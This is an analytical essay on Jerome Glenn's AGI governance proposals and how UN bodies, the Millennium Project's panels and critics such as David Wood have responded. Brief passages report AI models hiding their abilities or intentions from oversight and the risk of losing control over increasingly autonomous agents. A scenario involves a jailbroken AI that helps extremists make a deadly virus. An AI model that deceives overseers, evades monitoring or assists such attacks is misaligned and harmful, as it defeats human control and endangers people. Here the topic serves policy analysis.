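### Could a global body enforce anything?

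Critics on the panel pointed to the UN's record. It did not stop nuclear proliferation or the use of landmines, and it could not make countries keep their pledges on greenhouse gases. One panellist added chemical and biological weapons and drugs, and noted that inspectors could at least look for physical objects in those cases. AGI would be much harder to inspect. Some critics therefore wanted a UN agency that issues declarations and depends on goodwill. Another wanted to work through trade blocs and military alliances, which have more leverage over commercial and military research.

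According to the Millennium Project's summary, most participants recognised the common danger and concluded that some form of global governance, enforced by states, would be necessary. That doesn't show it is possible. Glenn's argument is better because it includes a precedent. During the Cold War, many people thought that a nuclear world war was inevitable, and shared fear of an arms race led to agreements to manage it. He expects fear of an uncontrolled AGI race to lead to similar agreements.

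Glenn's essay also contains the best counterexample, global warming. He wrote that people have known about its dangers for decades and there is still no international system to turn it around. He takes this as a reason to start early on AGI, but a critic could just as well take it as proof that shared danger isn't enough to produce such a system. The climate may be the closer comparison, because restraint is expensive immediately and a country that cheats gains from everyone else's restraint. The incentive to cheat would probably be stronger with AGI, since the cheating country might gain a lasting military lead.

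Aviation is a more hopeful model, and it closely resembles Glenn's system. One panellist said that each country has its own licences, inspections and penalties, and the UN coordinates them. Mechanics need licences, pilots take a test at least once a year, and regulators approve aircraft parts after testing. The panellist did not explain why countries comply, but part of the reason is that airlines need to land abroad and other states can turn unsafe ones away. A state could similarly keep uncertified AGI services out of its market. That would put pressure on a company with foreign customers, but hardly any on a government that wants an AGI for its own use.

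Other supporters preferred the nuclear model. One argued that no country should be free to develop AGI without global oversight, and another wanted sanctions severe enough to make every state sign. Glenn accepts that the comparison has limits, because uranium cannot rewrite its own atomic code and is not smarter than people. Nuclear inspections work largely because bombs require rare materials that inspectors can measure. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, but the design that would put those under international supervision got the most low ratings.

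In the Millennium Project's 2023 submission to the UN for the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology, Glenn wrote that even if countries agreed on the right initial conditions for AGI, a global system would still have to enforce them. The 2024 report leaves most of the enforcement to national governments. This is a sensible answer to people who doubt that the UN can police the world, but it doesn't deal with governments that are unwilling to enforce the rules on themselves. One panellist suggested an international court that could impose sanctions or seek compensation for the worst violations, but it would face the same difficulty if the offender were a great power.

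### Five scenarios to 2035

The final phase of the study produced scenarios rather than ratings. When work on it began in July 2024, the Millennium Project (2024) planned five scenarios to illustrate "a range of possible futures from failure to success". In August 2026 it published them, written by Goertzel, Wood, Glenn, the futurist Jose Cordeiro and Mariana Todorova, who represents Bulgaria on AI at UNESCO.

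Di Berardo (2026), in *Insights on AGI at the XVI HSE International Academic Conference*, summarised the approach behind each scenario. "Humanity Gets Lucky" is about proactive international cooperation, "ASI Awakens" is about decentralised models, and "UN AGI Governance" is about a multi-level system led by the UN. In "Robotto-san Becomes Prime Minister", institutions evolve and integrate rights. "Too Little, Too Late" is about institutional failure.

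Two of the five designs, decentralised AGI and a UN-led system, have a matching scenario. None of these scenario descriptions mentions a TransInstitution, supervised chips or separate divisions for ANI and AGI, so the panel's top-rated design seems to have no scenario.

"Too Little, Too Late" is probably a later version of Wood's *Dateline*, whose opening chapter has the same title. The narrator of *Dateline* is an isolated AI that has outlived humanity. People ignore repeated warnings, including a virus that extremists make with the help of a jailbroken AI and that kills nearly a billion people. A coalition of safety advocates then wins signatures for several pledges, including that an independent licensing body should audit advanced AI before release and that developers should keep working on tamper-proof remote off-switches. But politicians overlook violations, and secret developers with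 far more money win the race to superintelligence. After a conflict over the use of AI to repair the climate, malware disrupts communications and nuclear weapons launch unexpectedly.

This scenario is the most useful one for judging Glenn's proposals because its pledges are close to them. It shows how a licensing system could be formally established and still fail because the most dangerous developers never took part. It can't show how likely that is, because another writer could give the coalition the larger budget and have the same pledges save the world. Wood called the story "self-unfulfilling" and didn't present it as a prediction. He expected real governance to grow step by step from simpler beginnings.

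The choice of authors makes the scenarios even weaker evidence, because Goertzel and Glenn each have a favourite design to defend. A real test could have national agencies audit current AI systems while an independent team tries to hide violations, and then count how many the agencies missed.

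## How the United Nations and readers have responded

Glenn reached the United Nations through the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA), whose members are former presidents of the Assembly. The council's chair, Han Seung-soo, invited him to South Korea, according to a Korean article listed in The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). In October 2024 the council issued its Seoul Declaration, which called for a panel of AGI experts to give the Assembly a framework and guidelines. Wood quoted the panel's terms of reference in *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025). The terms define AGI almost exactly as the Millennium Project's study does.

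### The former presidents' panel

Glenn chaired the panel of nine. Its members included Stuart Russell and Jaan Tallinn, who had contributed to Phase 1 of the study, and Mariana Todorova, who chairs the Millennium Project's Bulgarian Node. The other members were Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist; Lan Xue, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance; Renan Araujo; Joon Ho Kwak; and José Jaime Villalobos. The panel delivered its report to the council in Bratislava in April 2025. According to UNCPGA's *Bratislava Declaration* (2025), a record 14 former presidents attended. The Millennium Project made the report public on 28 May.

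The panel made five proposals:

- **A special session** of the General Assembly on AGI, at which states would consider the other four proposals.
- **A global observatory** to follow research that could lead to AGI and give states early warnings.
- **A certification system** for secure and trustworthy AGI.
- **A UN framework convention** with risk tiers. The higher the tier, the stronger the international action, from technical standards and licensing to joint research facilities. It would also set red lines for development.
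- **A feasibility study** of a UN AGI agency, if possible by a fast-track process.

The panel asked for much less than Glenn does in the book. It mentioned national licensing, the basis of his system, only as one example of what the convention might require, and it asked only for a study of the agency. This is probably sensible diplomacy, since a state can agree to a study without accepting inspections.

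In the text that Wood quoted, the paragraph under the certification proposal's heading repeats a general sentence about preparing for AGI and contains nothing about certificates. The Dutch translation, UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)*, has the same problem. Glenn supplied the missing details in his May 2026 slides. Certification would cover the security, development and use of AGI, and someone would verify that a system was aligned, controlled and not deceptive.

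All nine members believed that developers could well build AGI within this decade. But the council had asked for a report stressing urgency, and its terms of reference already stated that many experts expected AGI within one to five years. The panel therefore did not reach its alarm through an open inquiry into whether AGI deserved the Assembly's attention.

### Who the council speaks for

The warning came from a council of former General Assembly presidents, who can't speak for the UN's member states. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* wrongly attributed it to the United Nations itself.

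The council's legal position is also modest. In a 2009 memorandum to the Assembly, Sergeyev, then Ukraine's ambassador, dated the council to 1997 (Wood gives 1992) and said it aimed to support the UN with its members' diplomatic experience. Ukraine, Saudi Arabia and Saint Lucia wanted the Assembly to grant it observer status. According to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*, the three states withdrew their draft after a debate in which delegations raised the problem of giving this status to non-governmental bodies, although several praised the former presidents' work.

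The council has good access to the UN. The panel formally submitted its report to the Assembly's president, and Glenn's colleagues later held briefings at UN side events and a dinner with the president. Supporters translated the report into several languages. But much of the early publicity came from inside the Millennium Project. Three of the five articles featured with its announcement were by Wood and by co-chairs of its Italian and Argentine Nodes. *A Race Against Time*, which demanded an immediate Assembly session and repeated Glenn's list of topics, comes from the South Asia Foresight Network, whose news the Millennium Project carries on its site.

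A special session needs a request from member states. In May 2026, a year after the report came out, Glenn still listed such a request as a step to discuss, which suggests that no state had made one. He also listed a draft UN treaty on AI and AGI, which Villalobos was leading work on at the Future of Life Institute.

### The UN's own scientific panel

In 2025, the General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members come from all regions and serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. Its job is to assess evidence without prescribing policy. The Assembly limited the panel to non-military AI, a gap it shares with the Millennium Project's survey.

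The May 2026 slides include a discouraging message from Bengio, whose place on both panels had seemed like an opportunity for Glenn. Bengio reported that the UN panel had no working group on AGI, though one group was studying misalignment and related security problems. He said most members cared more about current harms, inequality, human rights, the environment and the global South. Some members, including ordinary academics as well as people with ties to industry, resisted anything more hypothetical. Bengio expected the panel's report to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might follow.

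He turned out to be too pessimistic. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) put loss of control first in its discussion of AI agents. It found that the risk "grows significantly" as developers give systems more agency, and that existing oversight can't reliably detect a model that hides its abilities or intentions. It also described a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, which could make control harder.

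AGI, however, appears only in a passing sentence about how the meaning of "AI" has shifted. The panel plans briefs on subjects such as child safety, the environment and financial markets, but has announced none on AGI. It has therefore accepted much of Glenn's concern but has not adopted his categories.

Some of the panel's findings support Glenn's design. The panel wrote that without rigorous independent assessment, like that of medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. It also recommended measuring how systems behave after release, but through incident reports and anonymised data on how people use AI, which are much less intrusive than Glenn's built-in audit software. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument already in use but found little evidence of how well they work, which is a reason for caution about new proposals, including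 Glenn's.

The scientific panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every country had a seat, but GDN Online reported that the organisers did not intend the meeting to produce a treaty. Guterres named four priorities in his opening speech (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*): safety, red lines to protect human rights, capacity in poorer countries, and transparency about AI's environmental footprint. He proposed a child safety pledge and a global fund for AI skills, data and computing power. He mentioned neither AGI nor a special session. The dialogue will meet again in New York in 2027, when the panel's first full report is also due (United Nations, 2026).

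### Guterres's call for a global framework

Guterres went further at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he asked states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. The framework could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

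The table compares the call, as the news reports describe it, with Glenn's proposals.

| | Guterres's call | Glenn's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Powerful AI, including today's frontier systems | AGI, with separate rules for ANI and ASI |
| Main checks | Common baselines and testing methods | National licences, UN certification, continuous audits |
| Oversight | Independent, by a body not yet named | A UN AGI Agency |
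| Timetable | A framework by late 2027 | National licensing and an Assembly meeting by late 2028 |

Glenn and Guterres both want someone other than the developer to verify AI systems, and both cite nuclear energy and aviation as models. Guterres's plan is more practical in one respect, because a company couldn't escape it by arguing that its system is not yet AGI. But a baseline does little by itself. A regulator can withhold a licence, whereas the reports of Guterres's call mention no penalty for a developer who fails a test.

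Guterres had already used nearly the same words about baselines and verification in Geneva, where he presented the scientific panel's work as the common evidence for UN action, so Glenn should not get credit for the call. The two proposals are better seen as separate responses to some of the same worries.

Guterres will step down after ten years in office, before his deadline. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for AI rules based on human rights, argued in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that his successor would have to keep up the momentum. The United States may be a bigger obstacle than his departure. It opposed the creation of the scientific panel, and in September 2026 President Trump brought together AI executives to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels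 Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

### Who has praised the book

The Millennium Project's press release quoted three endorsements, all from people close to the project. Lan Xue called the book "a must read" for people who care about AGI policy, and Tallinn called it a comprehensive overview. Both sat on Glenn's panel. Tallinn is also one of the 55 and co-founded the institute that helped fund Phase 1. Csaba Korösi, who found the book eye-opening, is a former president of the General Assembly and so belongs to the group that convened the panel.

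Ben Goertzel wrote the foreword, where he called the book a roadmap and praised its mix of pragmatism and idealism. He founded SingularityNET, the survey's example of decentralised AGI. His support is still of some interest because he told the Millennium Project in 2023 that large corporations would capture heavy regulation. In the foreword he wrote that governing AGI is not a task for any single entity and will also need the cooperation of future AGI systems. That view fits his decentralised model at least as well as it fits a UN agency.

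The most informative response is Wood's review on dw2. Wood, who calls Glenn a friend, helped develop the 22 questions and conducted some of the interviews. He credited Glenn with combining many contradictory suggestions into a unified whole. He also noted that the book is priced like an academic textbook and suggested that readers ask their library to buy it.

None of these responses is an independent scholarly review. Glenn's think tank lists a piece about the book by Javier Vitale from September 2025, and a Finnish futures research centre's blog cited the book the same month. A citation shows only that someone found the book relevant. Academic reviews can take years to appear, so their absence so far is not a judgment on the book. But without them, the praise quoted in support of the book is little evidence of how specialists with no stake in it would judge its proposals.

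### Wood's case for a pause

Wood praises the book in his review but seriously disagrees with it. When he helped with the questions, his priority was governing AGI as it emerges. His priority now is a global pause on any new type of AI that could lead to self-improving AGI, until people can be justifiably confident that the result will be beneficial.

He thinks the world could get most of what it wants from AGI without taking the risk of building it, because wise use of AI only modestly more capable than the systems of August 2025 could bring abundance for everyone. He considers catastrophe possible even after a pause, but much more likely if the race continues.

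He put the chance of a pause at about two-thirds, which he called a ballpark estimate. One commenter on his diagram put it at 1%, and another said a pause was impossible. The reasons behind these estimates are more useful than the numbers, because none of the numbers comes from a calculation that others could check.

Critics argued that some AI organisations are ungovernable, so no pause could be global. Wood replied that powerful companies in China and the United States already comply with government controls, and that small laboratories are unlikely to make the breakthrough first. He also pointed to the 1980s, when the prospect of nuclear winter helped change the attitudes of American and Soviet leaders. He would build support in steps, starting with simple agreements among a few countries. Independent monitors and tamper-proof remote off-switches would let governments verify compliance.

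A commenter named Bill Trowbridge argued that the line between better AI and AGI is difficult to draw, so developers will probably keep making better AI until it becomes AGI. Wood answered that difficult distinctions are still worth making and referred to a proposal by the campaign group ControlAI. In his comparison of the two approaches, he accepted that a pause could fail if governments can't define the forbidden research, a rogue developer defects, or AGI moves to a black market. He also listed indefinite paralysis as a danger.

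The pause needs much of what Glenn's licensing needs, including a workable definition of AGI and auditors whom rival states trust. It would be easier to police in one respect, because an inspector would only have to establish that a forbidden project exists, while a licensing auditor has to judge whether an AGI is safe. But it would be harder to sustain, because everyone gives up the benefits at once and a country that cheats could take the lead. Wood himself suggested that states might call for a pause if they can't set up licensing and international governance in time, so it could be a fallback for Glenn's plan as well as an alternative.

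Events since the review have slightly strengthened Wood's case but also complicated it. By November 2026, according to The Brussels Times, figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue at full speed. That is more support than a 1% chance would suggest, though urging a slowdown is very different from accepting one. AI has also become much more capable since August 2025. A pause now would preserve more of the benefits Wood had in mind, but it would also begin when AI is closer to the systems he fears.

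### AGI or present harms

Many people at the UN also object that Glenn's priorities take time away from harms that AI is already causing. The scientific panel's report contains many examples. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". These harms have identifiable victims, and governments could begin to reduce them without first agreeing on what AGI is.

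The objection is also about power. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, and China has 15%. The panel cited a UN finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. In Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Geneva dialogue, described developing countries' fear that AI would advance too fast for them ever to catch up. A government with that fear has good reason to ask for computing power and training before it discusses superintelligence. The summit in Barbados asked for both and proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. Glenn's survey was poorly suited to finding such demands, since so few of its participants came from Africa.

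Glenn's reply is mainly about timing. He argued in Imagining the Digital Future's *Work must begin today on forging international agreements on global governance* that work should start as soon as possible because governing AGI will be so complex and difficult. The former presidents' panel added that AGI could emerge before the end of the decade, while national and international governance will take years to set up. Glenn also complains in his 2025 essay that people use one term for different kinds of AI, which makes rules for present tools seem to cover AGI when they don't. His panel also cited inequality as a reason for AGI rules, because a few countries or companies that controlled AGI could entrench their dominance.

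The argument about timing is strong. If a treaty takes five years and AGI takes three, waiting for proof of harm means having no treaty when it is needed. The scientific panel recognised that governments face the same dilemma with AI in general, because solid evidence may arrive only after their chance to act has passed. But the argument doesn't settle how much attention AGI should get, and some of its supporters make it badly. Fair Observer's *The UN's New AI Panel* (2026), an opinion piece calling for the UN panel to make AGI its main focus, compared worries about ordinary AI to the Y2K computer scare and predicted that people would get past them. That comparison is unlikely to persuade a government whose citizens are suffering from deepfakes or dangerous mistranslations.

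Glenn's insistence on AGI as a separate category may also lose him support. The scientific panel agreed to discuss deception, loss of control and AI that improves AI when the subject was AI agents, which already exist. Members who resisted hypothetical risks could accept these because there was evidence to examine. Glenn has meanwhile moved in the other direction, arguing in an interview recorded during the Geneva dialogue that there were already signs of emerging superintelligence and that the window for anticipatory action might be closing rapidly (Di Berardo, 2026, *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society*). If he is right, rules that apply only once a system counts as AGI could come too late, and rules for frontier systems would be a better place to start.

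The two causes conflict less in practice than in debates about priorities. The scientific panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Such a country could pass Glenn's licensing law but would have to rely on foreign auditors, or on the developer, to decide who gets a licence. His system would therefore also need, early on, the money and training that poorer countries are asking for.
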